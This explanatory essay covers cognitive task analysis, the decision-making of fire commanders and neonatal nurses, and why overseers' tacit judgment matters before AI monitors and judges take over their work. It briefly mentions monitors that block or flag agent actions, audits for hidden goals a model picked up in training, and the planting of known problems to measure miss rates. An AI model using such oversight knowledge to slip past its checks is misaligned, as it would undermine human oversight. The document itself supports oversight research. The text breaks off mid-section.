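# Mapping what human overseers of AI do before automating their judgment

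## Cognitive task analysis and the work of overseeing AI

Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview and observation methods for finding out how skilled people notice, judge and decide, including the parts of their skill that they would not think to mention. The name dates from the 1970s. Researchers have mostly used the methods to write training courses and design equipment for people such as firefighters, nurses and pilots. The methods are relevant to AI because checking AI systems is also skilled human work, and developers now give some of that work to other AI models. Anyone who automates a job first needs a description of it. If that description comes from the manual, the automated version can unintentionally leave out the judgment that made the job work.

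*Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by looking toward downtown and counting how many floors of the buildings she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at ten in the morning, she reckoned that pilots would be stuck until after lunch. The rule was valuable, but no formal operating procedure would ever contain it. A forecasting program built from the official procedures would lack this rule, and its designers would have no reason to suspect a gap. Hoffman holds that everyone who works in a complex setting has knowledge and strategies missing from the documents, some of which depart from what the person is supposed to do. This is a generalisation from years of fieldwork, whereas studies of surgeons come closer to a measurement.

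### What people know and do not say

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but does not, or cannot, state without help. In *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, a report for the US Army, Klein and MacGregor (1988) take the idea from the philosopher Michael Polanyi and treat it as the core of expertise. A beginner works from facts and rules held in conscious memory. With years of practice, the steps run together, speed up and stop needing attention, and the expert can no longer list them. Experts may also leave knowledge unstated because nobody asked or because a shortcut they use is against the rules.

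An ordinary task analysis lists a job's visible steps. According to Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, the weakness of such lists became obvious as machines took over physical, repetitive work and left people with the parts that need thought. For example, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, drew up two checklists for colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. One lists steps, such as passing the scope through a particular bend in the colon, and the other lists decisions, such as determining how hard you can push without causing harm. A video of the procedure shows the scope going round the bend, but not how the surgeon knew when to stop pushing.

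### An interview about one bad day

The best-established technique is the critical decision method, an interview that takes an expert back through one difficult real incident, decision by decision. It grew out of a study of fire commanders. Klein and MacGregor explain that the method uses difficult incidents because expertise shows in unusual cases that went well only thanks to someone experienced. According to them, an expert has little to say about routine cases, where the knowledge has become automatic, and is a novice on a wholly new problem.

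So the interviewer first looks for such a case, usually from the past three months and preferably one that a less experienced person might have botched. Mistakes also qualify. Klein and MacGregor found that memory for these events seemed good even after a year or more, since lives were sometimes at stake and people had talked the events over since. (Talking an event over can also tidy it up, which is a reason to prefer the recent ones.)

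The expert then tells the whole story while the interviewer mostly keeps quiet. This gives the interviewer an overview of the event and shows the expert that the interviewer is there to listen rather than interrogate.

Next the two of them go back over the incident and build a timeline of what happened, how long each part took, and what the expert could see or had been told at each point where a different action was possible. Often the expert draws a map as well. The second pass exposes gaps and contradictions in the first account. It also brings back details because the expert approaches the same events from another direction, a technique that eyewitness researchers had already found useful.

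The interviewer asks detailed questions only after this. Some are about cues, which are pieces of information that change what a skilled person thinks is going on. For example, a fire commander judges the heat of a fire from the colour of its smoke. The interviewer asks what the expert noticed, what it seemed to mean, what the goal was at that moment and what the expert expected to happen next. The most informative moments are those when the expert's understanding of the situation changed. New information may only add detail to the existing plan, or it may overturn the plan, as when a commander realises that a fire has gone too far to put out and that the residents have to leave at once. The interviewer also asks about earlier incidents that came to mind. One commander ordered a crowd moved back because he remembered a billboard crashing into the street after its supports burned away.

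Other questions are about options, such as "What else could you have done?" and "What might somebody else have done, and why did you not do it?" In one rescue, a commander had to get an unconscious woman off an overpass. He thought of the usual harness but saw that it would not work, then considered and rejected a second piece of standard equipment, and finally used a ladder belt. A log of the rescue would include the ladder belt but not the two options he rejected.

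The interviewer finishes with "what if" questions, asking what would have happened if the expert had not acted, or where a less experienced officer would have gone wrong. The answers bring out expectations that the expert had never needed to put into words. A full interview can take up to two hours and may produce an inventory of cues. In a study of paramedics, Klein and his colleagues compiled an inventory for recognising heart attack victims, including before the standard symptoms appeared, and it became the basis of a training video.

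There are many other techniques; Militello points to a review that classified more than 100. The main ones are these:

- In think-aloud protocol analysis, a person says what is going through their mind while doing a task, and an analyst codes the recording.
- A task diagram breaks a job into three to six steps and marks the ones that take hard thinking.
- A knowledge audit asks for short examples of particular skills, such as spotting that something is amiss or overruling faulty equipment.
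- In a simulation interview, the expert works through a prepared scenario and then answers questions about it.
- A repertory grid starts from three cases at a time and the question of how two of them are alike and the third different.
- Multidimensional scaling turns ratings of how similar various concepts are into a map of the field.
- Lens modelling skips questions about reasoning altogether: the researcher varies the information in a set of cases, collects the expert's judgments and fits an equation that estimates how much weight each cue carried.

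Militello and colleagues combined the task diagram, knowledge audit and simulation interview in the 1990s for use by people without a psychology degree. Morozova, Martindale and Currie (2017), in *Identifying the Cognitive Demands on Experts' Decision Making in Liver Transplantation*, used the first two with four transplant surgeons. They identified eleven demanding parts of the operation, including judging in advance how hard it would be and choosing the team accordingly. The surgeons found it hard to recall cases in which their skill had prevented a complication, because nothing had happened to make those cases memorable. Any interview based on remembered incidents will have this problem, including interviews with people who are good at checking AI systems, since they will also have many days when their skill keeps anything from going wrong.

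### How much experts leave out

Sullivan and colleagues filmed three colorectal surgeons, all known as outstanding teachers, while each taught a colonoscopy to a junior trainee. They asked the surgeons to think out loud and be as thorough as they could. Afterwards each surgeon described the procedure again from memory, and then a researcher interviewed each one while going through the video. The team used the interviews to list 26 essential steps and the decision points, then checked what each surgeon had said while teaching against both lists.

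| Share described while teaching | Surgeon A | Surgeon B | Surgeon C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps: what to do | 61% | 46% | 50% |
| Steps: how to do it | 50% | 30% | 26% |
| Decision points | 43% | 25% | 38% |

Even the most thorough of the three left out more than half of the decisions. The figures deserve some caution. The list came from the same three surgeons, a single analyst compiled it, and no agreed standard for the procedure existed to compare it with. Sullivan and colleagues also give the length of the decision list as 14 in some places and 16 in others. (The percentages fit 16 better, since a quarter of 14 is not a whole number.)

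A later study, *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012), compared three ways of having ten trauma surgeons describe how to put an emergency shunt, a temporary tube that keeps blood flowing, into the main artery of the thigh. Four surgeons described the procedure from memory. Five did so with instruments and visual aids in front of them, which helped them remember steps. One surgeon, chosen at random, had a cognitive task analysis interview, and an eleventh surgeon approved the resulting protocol. The surgeons working from memory alone left out nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. Clark and colleagues rate the interview as about 70% more complete and accurate than the other descriptions, but they interviewed only one surgeon.

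*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations of experts* (2014) uses a better yardstick, a "gold standard" list of 46 items for cricothyrotomy, in which a surgeon cuts an emergency airway through the front of the neck. Researchers filmed three experts teaching the procedure and then interviewed them, and they interviewed three more surgeons to help build the list. While teaching, the experts left out on average 71% of the background knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions, though the list contained only five decisions. They explained how to carry out an action just 13% of the time. In the interviews, the average expert covered 44% of the list before any prompting and 66% with it, so even with prompting, one interview with one expert is not enough.

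*The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy* (Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues, 2011) describes how researchers make such a list. The researchers interviewed six trauma surgeons separately about the same airway procedure, wrote up each account and sent it back to its surgeon for correction. They then merged the six accounts into one document and sent it to all six surgeons for further changes. The result is an expert consensus, which is about as good as a standard gets when there is no independent answer to check it against. But it will omit any habit that all six surgeons share and none can put into words.

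Campbell and colleagues tested whether the recovered knowledge helps trainees by randomly assigning 26 of them to a normal lesson or one based on the list. Surgeons who did not know which lesson each trainee had received then scored their performance on a model neck. The trainees taught from the list averaged 17.75 points out of 19, against 15.14 for the others, but a written test showed no significant difference. The result is encouraging, but the scoring checklist came from the same interviews as the lesson, and the instructor for the list-based group was one of the surgeons interviewed.

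Clark and Sullivan co-authored all four studies, so the studies hardly count as four independent confirmations. The exact percentages would probably change with other surgeons and other lists. But in all four studies, good experts who were trying to be complete left out a large share of their decisions.

### Can people report their own thinking at all?

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no access to the causes of their own judgments and that, when asked for a reason, they produce a plausible one. If so, a skilled interviewer might get longer answers that are no more accurate. Klein and MacGregor cite this argument themselves, and warn that "why" questions in particular push people to elaborate on their reasoning in ways that have little to do with their actual thinking.

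Part of the reply is that the critical decision method relies on other questions. "What did you see when you came round the corner?" asks for a memory of an event, which the interviewer can sometimes check against a radio log or a colleague's account. But some of the standard questions do ask how the expert chose an option and what rule applied. The method also most needs to reach the fast decisions that experts make by recognition, and Klein and MacGregor admit that cues were especially hard to get for those.

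Other replies appeal to evidence, much of which Militello collects. Fire commanders and other interviewees have given the same account of an incident when asked again three and five months later. This shows that their accounts are stable, but not that they are correct. In another study, nurses who had taken no part in the interviews judged the findings to be accurate, specific and useful, and the findings included skills missing from the existing training material. This is stronger evidence, because a made-up reason would have to convince other experts as well. It could still convince them if the whole profession shares the same mistaken account of how it works.

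The best reply to Nisbett and Wilson's objection is to test what people report instead of relying on it. If someone says in an interview, "I look at the colour of the smoke", researchers can change the colour and see whether the person's judgment changes. Lens modelling works like this, and Klein and MacGregor recommend it as a cross-check on interviews. The objection is therefore a good reason not to build an automated checker straight from interview notes, but a much weaker reason to skip the interviews, because without them researchers would not know to test smoke colour.

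### Who oversees AI

From here on, "overseer" means a person who checks, grades, tests or can stop an AI system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to an acceptable level. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe. Because it is deliberate, somebody has to give particular people the role and train them for it.

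Several people usually share the work of oversight. In a hospital that uses AI to read scans, a radiologist corrects the system's report on one patient, a developer watches for declining accuracy across many patients and retrains the system, and a compliance officer can demand retraining after complaints. Gaube and colleagues call these the real-time, systemic and compliance layers of oversight. They also list ways oversight fails, such as when overseers miss errors, notice them but intervene badly, or add their own biases. In the worst arrangement, overseers are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

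European law uses a narrower idea of oversight. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises what Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act require for high-risk systems. Oversight must take place while the system is in use, and the overseer must be able to intervene, for instance by stopping the system or overriding its output. The deploying organisation must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The report also lists conditions for effective oversight: enough power over the system, suitable access to the relevant facts, and intentions that fit the role.

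Access to the relevant facts is where cognitive task analysis comes in. Nobody can design a screen that shows an overseer the right information without knowing which information good overseers use, and neither the law nor the definition settles that. It has to come from studying particular jobs. Five such jobs cover much of the oversight of today's general-purpose AI models:

- Approving actions. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps using software tools. Before it runs a command or changes a file, it may have to wait for a person to allow the action.
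- Reading transcripts. A transcript is the full record of an agent's run, with its instructions, messages, tool calls and results. Reviewers read it afterwards to find out what the agent did.
- Grading open-ended work, such as a report or a piece of advice, which has no single right answer. Graders often work from a rubric, a set of written criteria.
- Red teaming, in which testers attack a system on purpose to find out how it can go wrong.
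- Auditing for hidden goals, in which investigators look for an aim that a model has picked up in training and does not show openly.

AI models already do some of this work. An AI judge scores or classifies another model's output or record. An AI monitor checks an agent's actions as they happen and can block or flag them. Giving either of them a defined part of an overseer's job is a handover, whether or not a person remains involved. Little of an overseer's work is visible. Someone approving an agent's command reads a line of text and presses a key, and what distinguishes a good approver from a careless one happens before the keypress.

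### Counting errors and agreement

A human checker and an automated one can be compared by their miss rate, the share of real problems they let through, and their false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases they flag. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful, and an overseer stops 15 of the harmful ones along with 49 of the 980 harmless ones. The miss rate is 5 in 20, or 25%, and the false alarm rate is 49 in 980, or 5%. Neither rate means much alone, since a checker could avoid every false alarm by flagging nothing, or every miss by flagging everything. Because harmful actions are rare in this example, 49 of the overseer's 64 interventions were mistakes, even though the false alarm rate was only 5%.

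Often nobody knows the right answer, and researchers can only ask whether two raters agree. Raw agreement flatters them when most cases are harmless. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 transcripts, each flag 50, and give the same verdict on 93% of them. They have only 15 flagged transcripts in common, and if each had flagged 5% at random, they would still have agreed on 90.5%. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, is therefore 0.025 divided by 0.095, or about 0.26. Even a high kappa would not prove the reviewers right, because two people with the same training can overlook the same problems. To estimate a miss rate, researchers need cases whose problems they already know, and often they can get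 these only by planting the problems themselves.

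## How fire commanders decide

The critical decision method came out of a study that the US Army commissioned in 1985 to learn how experienced people make decisions in a hurry. Fire commanders, the officers who direct crews and equipment at a fire, don't have time to follow the textbook method of listing the options, choosing criteria, scoring every option on each of them and picking the highest total. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) asked commanders what they did instead. Most of the time, the commanders had considered only one option. The researchers had guessed that commanders would save time by comparing only two options, and had thought this was a radical idea.

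### 156 decisions

Twenty-six officers from seven fire departments described 32 difficult or unusual incidents: 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak. The officers all had at least 12 years' experience, and the average was 23. The researchers divided each incident into decision points, meaning moments when the officer could have acted differently, and worked out how the officer had arrived at each action. They kept separate figures for one enormous fire at an oil pumping station, which made up three of the 32 incidents.

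| How the officer arrived at an action | Pumping station fire | All other incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar type of situation and acted | 10 | 117 | 127 |
| Compared options | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Constructed a new option | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| All decision points | 22 | 134 | 156 |

(Elsewhere Klein and colleagues put the number of comparisons at 16, which makes little difference.) In 78% of the decisions, officers chose an action in under a minute, not counting the time they spent working out what sort of fire they had. The researchers came to think this assessment was often more important than the choice of action.

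The officers rarely thought of themselves as having made decisions. Klein (1995), in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, recalls one who insisted that he never made any. When Klein asked about his last fire, the officer described parking the truck, getting out the hoses and going into the house. Klein asked why he went in when he could have sprayed water from outside, and the officer explained that this would only have driven the fire deeper into the house. He had taken account of the type of fire, the structure of the house and the distance to the neighbours, but he had never considered staying outside as an option.

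When Klein and colleagues pressed an officer about such a choice, the officer gave exceptions. Spraying from the far side might be right if nobody was inside, the house was not worth saving, or the buildings next to it were in danger. It takes experience to know when the simple-sounding rule "Attack the source of the fire" applies.

In the few cases where officers compared options, they typically weighed two on a single criterion, such as safety or speed. One officer had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned, and chose a ladder over what was left of the staircase. Deliberating did not guarantee a better result. During the gas leak, a captain wondered whether to break into an empty house or look for someone with a key. He looked for the key, partly because he disliked the public image of firefighters as "ax-wielding morons". Nobody found it, his crew eventually forced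 the door, and the house later exploded. He thought afterwards that he should have broken in sooner.

### The room that was too quiet

At three decision points, the officer acted because the situation did not match what he knew. The best example is a house fire in which a captain took his crew onto the ground floor, where flames were shooting up now and then in a back room. It looked routine, so they sprayed the flames. The water should have cooled the room, but the room stayed very hot. It was also unusually quiet. The captain, who habitually left the ear flaps of his mask open, noticed both. He did not know what was wrong, but he ordered his crew out, and the floor collapsed shortly afterwards. The main fire had been in the basement, so spraying the visible flames did little, and the floor had presumably muffled the noise.

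A fire that could heat a room like that should have been loud, and a small, quiet one should have responded to water. Klein and colleagues infer that this mismatch alerted the captain. He credited a "sixth sense", though he also said, "The quietness got me." A checklist that treated temperature and noise as separate danger signs could easily have missed the danger, because the noise level on its own was reassuring. Noticing the problem required expectations about how a fire's heat, noise and response to water fit together.

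The story comes in two versions. In one, the crew got out and the floor fell within a minute. In the other, the captain stayed behind because his men thought a colleague was missing (he had sent the man outside for a break), and he escaped through a window when the next room's floor gave way. He described the fire ten years after it happened. Both versions include the heat, the quiet and the ineffective water, so the cues seem more reliable than the sequence of events.

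A second officer also credited a sixth sense for leaving a dance hall two or three minutes before its floor collapsed. He and three firefighters had felt their way through the dark over a warm wooden floor, with the temperature rising and the fire crackling below. Then he had a strange feeling of being completely alone and ordered everyone out. Those signs of fire could explain why he ordered them out, but they make it harder to understand why the crew had gone in so far.

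An experienced person may still fail to act on a mismatch. Klein examined 25 poor decisions and found that lack of experience was by far the most common cause, followed by lack of timely information. In a third group of cases, the decision maker had the information but explained away each clue. The captain in the house could have done the same by telling himself that fires are hot and that the quiet meant he was winning.

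### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein and colleagues turned their findings into the recognition-primed decision model, a description of how experienced people find a workable action without comparing it with others. It has four steps:

1. The commander takes in the cues and recognises a type of situation. These types come from many earlier incidents that have merged in memory. The researchers asked specifically about individual past events, and found only three decisions that drew on one.
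2. Recognition brings several things to mind together: what will probably happen next, which cues to watch, which goals are realistic and what people usually do.
3. If there is time, the commander tests the usual action by imagining it in this particular place. If it works, the commander goes ahead. If it has a flaw, the commander adjusts it, or drops it and tests the next action that comes to mind.
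4. The commander compares what happens with what should have happened. If the two differ, the commander reconsiders what type of situation this is.

A car crash shows the third step. The driver was unconscious, the doors had jammed, and other firefighters were shouting for the hydraulic tool that prises metal apart, which was the standard method. But the officer in charge of the rescue squad saw that the roof was almost off. He spent a few seconds imagining lifting the driver out through the top, including the angle and where he would support the man's back. He ran through it at least twice, found no problem and gave the order. The rescue worked, but a mental test can only find problems that a person thinks to imagine, and he had not imagined that the driver's legs would be caught under the dashboard. Others had to free them before the driver could be lifted out.

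The fourth step depends on knowing how soon a sign should appear. At a plastics factory, a commander directed water at what he thought was the source of the fire. If he had been right, the smoke would have started turning white within 30 to 60 seconds. It didn't, so he concluded the fire was burning further inside.

Reconsidering the situation can change the goal as well as the method. A captain called to an apartment building expected burning rubbish but found flames climbing a laundry chute. Firefighters stop a fire in a vertical shaft by getting above it, so he sent hoses to higher floors, but the fire was ahead of them each time. When he saw signs of it at the front of the top floor, he realised how far it had spread and made evacuation the priority. The front stairs, which had hardly mattered until then, became important as the residents' way out.

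The model also has a drawback, as the end of the overpass rescue shows. Ladder belts are sized for firefighters in heavy coats, and the slender woman slid through the one the officer had chosen. Luckily, she fell into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The officer realised only later that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. Someone who takes the first option that seems good enough, a strategy the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, may never think of a better one. In most fires, the time saved is probably worth that risk.

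### A fire that nobody recognised

The pumping station fire shows what happened when the first step failed. On Christmas night in 1983, an oil tank burst at a station that pumped oil and gas to the American Midwest, and the burning oil made a wall of flame more than 50 feet high. The wind chill was −40°F, and there were no hydrants. Fire companies came from six small towns, and none of them had seen a fire like it. Everyone wore masks against the cold, which made it hard to tell who was in charge.

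The chiefs now did roughly what the textbooks describe. They held meetings, searched for options and argued over the advantages of each. They tried spraying foam from a ladder truck across the road, but the wind broke it up. They set aside the third day just to plan. "Our heads were like stone," one said. Containing the fire took a week. Recognition accounted for 10 of the 22 decisions in this fire (45%), compared with 87% in the other incidents. All nine decisions that took more than five minutes came from this fire.

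Inexperience may not explain the whole difference, because the chiefs also had more time and were deciding as a committee. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the group setting may explain much of the deliberation. A later study of forest fires has a similar problem. Taynor, Klein and Thordsen (1990), in *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting*, followed 17 experienced commanders and analysed 110 of their decisions. The commanders mostly relied on recognition for their own jobs on the fire, but compared options in the majority of organisational decisions, such as negotiating for resources. They may have done so because they knew less about negotiation than about fire, or because the people they negotiated with wanted to hear the alternatives.

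Taynor and colleagues summarise better evidence from an earlier comparison of city commanders. Relatively inexperienced commanders deliberated over options more than very experienced ones did. When the experienced commanders deliberated, they more often considered what was going on than what to do.

The first outside experts to reach the pumping station fire, specialists from an oil company, boasted of their courage and ignored the chain of command. Their truck needed fuel and then froze. Two men from another company arrived at four in the morning and helped to end the fire. The chiefs could see that these two knew exactly what to do. The chiefs described both groups after they knew who had succeeded, which may have coloured their accounts.

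### How well the findings hold up

Klein and colleagues studied how commanders decide and did not set out to measure whether they decided well, though they noticed errors of judgment in some incidents. They had no second group of commanders who faced the same fires and compared options, so their results cannot show that recognition works better. They presented the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not firm proof of the model.

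Memory may also have distorted the accounts, since 13 of the 32 incidents were more than a year old. People might forget their hesitation and remember only what they did. Taynor and colleagues could partly check this because they held some interviews during the forest fires and others three or five months later. Instant recognition followed by automatic action made up 38% of the decisions described on site and 23% of those described later. The difference could be chance, but if people had forgotten their hesitation, the later share should have been higher than the on-site share.

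The 1985 team did not formally measure whether two people would classify the same decision alike. Coding a single incident took three to seven hours, so colleagues read and criticised each other's work instead. In the forest fire study, two coders independently classified 18 decisions. They agreed 94% of the time on how the commander had chosen the action, and 89% on whether the commander had recognised the situation. This is reassuring, although the sample was small and the percentages are not corrected for chance agreement.

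A less obvious weakness is what the researchers counted as a decision. Officers usually could not name an alternative, so the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes suggested something themselves. The harder they looked for alternatives, the more "decisions without comparison" they would find, so the 81% share for recognition is only approximate. This problem does not affect the number of comparisons. Not counting the pumping station, officers reported only ten in 29 incidents, even though the researchers had chosen difficult cases and asked about deliberation first. But an interview cannot detect comparisons that people make unconsciously.

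*The role of expertise in dynamic risk assessment* (Okoli, Watt and colleagues, 2016) analysed 65 decisions from critical decision method interviews with 16 experienced officers in Britain and Nigeria. The officers followed standard procedure in about 25% of the decisions, adapted it in 63% and improvised in 12%. Under standard procedure, for instance, officers call for more fire engines when necessary, but they must judge for themselves when that is and how many to request. One officer with 32 years' experience stopped a junior colleague from requesting 12 and told him to ask for 15. Another chose a smaller hose than the fire seemed to need, because he had seen cracks in the walls and feared that a heavy flow of water would bring the building down. These accounts also depend on memory, but the proportions would have to be far off for the manual to cover most of the decisions.

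### When intuition deserves trust

Klein's admiration for experts put him at odds with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he understood each candidate and could tell who would do well. He continued to feel this way even after results from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless.

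The two men spent several years working out where they disagreed, and found that they mostly did not. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, argue that an expert's intuition deserves trust only under two conditions:

- The environment has to be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs that are reliably connected with what happens next.
- The expert must have had an adequate chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

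Firefighting meets both conditions fairly well. A building that is about to collapse probably gives some warning, and a commander who sprays the wrong place finds out within a minute or so. Share prices fail the first condition, because any public information that could predict a price would already have changed it. The chiefs at the pumping station did not meet the second, because they had never had the chance to learn the regularities in oil fires.

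Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for spotting hospital patients about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between. He was infecting them, so his predictions kept coming true, and practice only made him trust his intuition more.

Asking experts how sure they are doesn't help either. Kahneman and Klein point out that skilled intuitions and bad guesses can feel the same, and that confidence often depends on how well the evidence fits together, even if the evidence is poor. One of the 1985 commanders arrived at a factory late at night, saw no lights or cars, and decided at once not to search for people. The signs all suggested the building was empty, but a man inside had started the fire with a heater and escaped on his own, and his car was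 still nearby. The commander might easily never have heard about him.

Skill in one part of a job does not guarantee skill in the rest. Kahneman and Klein give the example of auditors, who may be expert with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Their source is a fellow researcher, not a published test. One likely reason for the difference is that fraudsters try to keep auditors' mistakes from being discovered.

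The two conditions also affect when a formula should replace an expert. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgments with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies and the experts in eight, with no real difference in the other 65. Kahneman and Klein think rules do better when cues are weak, because rules apply them consistently, and when a task is so predictable that the main danger is a lapse of attention. But a good rule requires a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and conditions that stay much the same. The captain in the quiet room had none of these. Someone also still has to supervise the rule, although people tend to become less watchful once an algorithm is making the decisions.

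### Experts whose errors stay hidden

Many experts never find out about most of their mistakes. Suppose an inspector checks a batch with 20 faulty items, catches five and misses 15. If she later learns of only one of the 15, she will think she missed one fault in six, or about 17%, when she actually missed 75%. Her false alarms can stay hidden too, if nobody rechecks the items she rejects. By contrast, a fire commander who pulls a crew out too early can see that the floor held.

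Under these conditions, years of service are weak evidence of skill. The inspector may still be good at her job, perhaps because she learned it somewhere with better feedback, but neither her record nor her confidence can show whether she is. Her colleagues' good opinion may not show it either, since they see the same incomplete results. This is a problem for cognitive task analysis because researchers usually choose interviewees by reputation. A careful interview could then produce a detailed and honest list of cues that do not work, and anyone who automated the job from that list would copy the mistakes.

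Using a formula would not solve the problem, because its designers need to know which past cases were faulty, and the inspector's records contain only the faults that someone noticed. An automated inspector trained on those records would learn to miss the same faults she does, and more consistently. Both the inspector and the formula's designers need cases with known answers. If she saw the answers soon after each judgment, these cases could also give her the feedback that her job doesn't provide.

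## How neonatal nurses detect early illness

Nurses in neonatal intensive care look after premature and seriously ill newborns. One of the worst dangers to these babies is sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment matters, but the babies cannot describe how they feel, and blood tests take time. Some experienced nurses recognise a dangerous infection before the test comes back positive. They usually learn fairly soon whether they were right, which gives them a better chance of developing skill than an inspector who never hears about the faults she misses.

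Crandall and Getchell-Reiter published a study of neonatal nurses in 1993, which Kahneman and Klein summarise. At first the nurses could not explain how they made their judgments, so an ordinary interview might have missed the cues they used. When interviewers asked about particular babies, as the critical decision method does, the nurses described a range of cues and patterns. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so an alarm system adapted from adult medicine could have classed them as signs of health.

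Crandall and another colleague confirmed the findings with nurses at a second hospital, so the cues applied beyond one ward. They also wrote a training programme for new nurses, which spread widely. But Kahneman and Klein give no miss rate or false alarm rate for the nurses' hunches.

### A disease with ordinary early signs

A second illness is necrotising enterocolitis, in which part of a baby's bowel becomes infected and dies, often leaving a hole. It affects between 1% and 8% of babies in neonatal intensive care and kills 20% to 40% of those who get it. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) explains that it is hard to catch because the early signs look like those of an immature digestive system, and almost every baby on the ward will show each of them at some point.

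Militello's team interviewed 19 nurses from three hospitals. Fourteen averaged ten years in neonatal intensive care, and their managers had nominated them as experts in assessing patients. The other five had one to three years in the specialty.

The team asked each nurse to describe one incident in which she suspected the disease and was right, one in which she suspected it and was wrong, and one in which she missed the early signs or attributed them to something else. Most interviews about expertise collect only successes, which can mislead. A nurse may remember that a swollen belly came before every case she caught, but this means little if most babies with swollen bellies don't have the disease. Her false alarms show how often that happens, and her misses show what the disease looks like when the familiar cues are absent or have another explanation.

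The researchers divided each incident wherever the nurse's assessment changed. They counted 117 of these shifts, an average of 3.8 per incident, which implies about 31 incidents. If all 19 nurses had supplied all three kinds of incident, there would have been 57, so many evidently did not. Militello also sorted the cues by how worried the nurse was, but does not report which cues distinguished correct suspicions from false alarms, so the study is better evidence of what worries nurses than of which worries are justified.

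Two raters independently coded 24 of the shifts. Kappa was 0.81 for the cues, 0.82 for the nurse's level of concern, 0.74 for whether she suspected the disease and 0.50 for what she did. Oddly, the raters agreed least about her actions, which should be the most visible part of the job. All of these figures are imprecise because they come from only 24 shifts.

The textbooks of the time tended to list the signs of the disease without separating early ones from late ones, and said little about anything outside the abdomen. Militello used the interviews to sort the signs into three groups, each with a typical response:

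| Group | Signs | What an experienced nurse does |
|---|---|---|
| Early bowel signs | Growing belly, stomach contents coming back up the feeding tube, hidden blood in the stool, visible loops of bowel, vomiting | With one or two, begins to suspect the disease and looks for more |
| Signs of infection | Poor circulation, changes in colour or activity, more pauses in breathing or slow heartbeats, changing need for oxygen, unstable temperature, the "look of the baby" | With two or more early bowel signs as well, usually tells a doctor or senior nurse, so that feeding can stop |
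| Late bowel signs | Discoloured, hard or tender belly, no bowel sounds, visible blood in the stool, a dramatic change in any early sign | With any of these, calls a doctor at once |

### How weak signs add up

A little arithmetic shows why combinations matter so much. Suppose that 2% of babies have the disease, and that a certain sign appears in 60% of babies who have it and 10% of those who don't. (These figures are invented.) The sign is six times as common in sick babies, so it multiplies the odds of disease by six:

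- With one sign, the probability rises from 2% to 11%.
- With two such signs, it is 42%.
- With three, it is 82%.

Many babies would get help too late if nurses waited for certainty before calling a doctor, but a nurse who called for every single sign would be wrong about nine times in ten.

The calculation assumes that the signs are independent in healthy babies, but they often aren't. A badly tolerated feed might cause both a swollen belly and fluid in the feeding tube, so the second sign adds little evidence. The feed is less likely to explain why the baby has also turned grey and stopped moving much. This is probably why the nurses took signs of infection so seriously when they appeared alongside bowel signs. A program that only counted abnormal signs would not distinguish a sign of infection from another bowel sign.

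The nurses also judged each sign in light of the baby's history. When something was out of range, an experienced nurse searched the chart for a possible explanation. A belly measurement is hard to interpret without the previous day's, and frequent pauses in breathing are less alarming in a baby who has always had them.

Explaining clues away was one cause of bad decisions in Klein's research, but neonatal nurses have to do it because nearly every sign has an innocent explanation when it occurs alone. Knowing which other signs will follow if the disease is developing protects them, because they can look for those signs. A fire commander who waits for the smoke to turn white does much the same thing.

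Militello was surprised to find few differences between the experienced and less experienced nurses. She suggests that two years of nursing, which all of the less experienced group had, may be enough to learn these strategies. That could be right, but five nurses are too few to settle it. The interviews also measured what nurses could recount about incidents they had chosen, so two nurses might give equally good accounts of the signs even if one notices them hours earlier.

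Based on the interviews, Militello recommended electronic charts that show changes over time and highlight unexpected values but leave the judgment to the nurse. Three decades later, Militello reports that sepsis training built from similar interviews at a children's hospital has improved recognition of sepsis and patient outcomes.

### A computer takes over the watch

Many American hospitals now have software that estimates the risk of sepsis. The best-studied example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which is for adults and did not come from interviews with nurses. Its maker, Epic Systems, sells electronic medical records that cover 54% of patients in the United States by the company's own count, according to Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024). The first version, released in 2018, is a statistical formula that gives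 each patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. If the score passes a threshold the hospital chooses, the staff get an alert.

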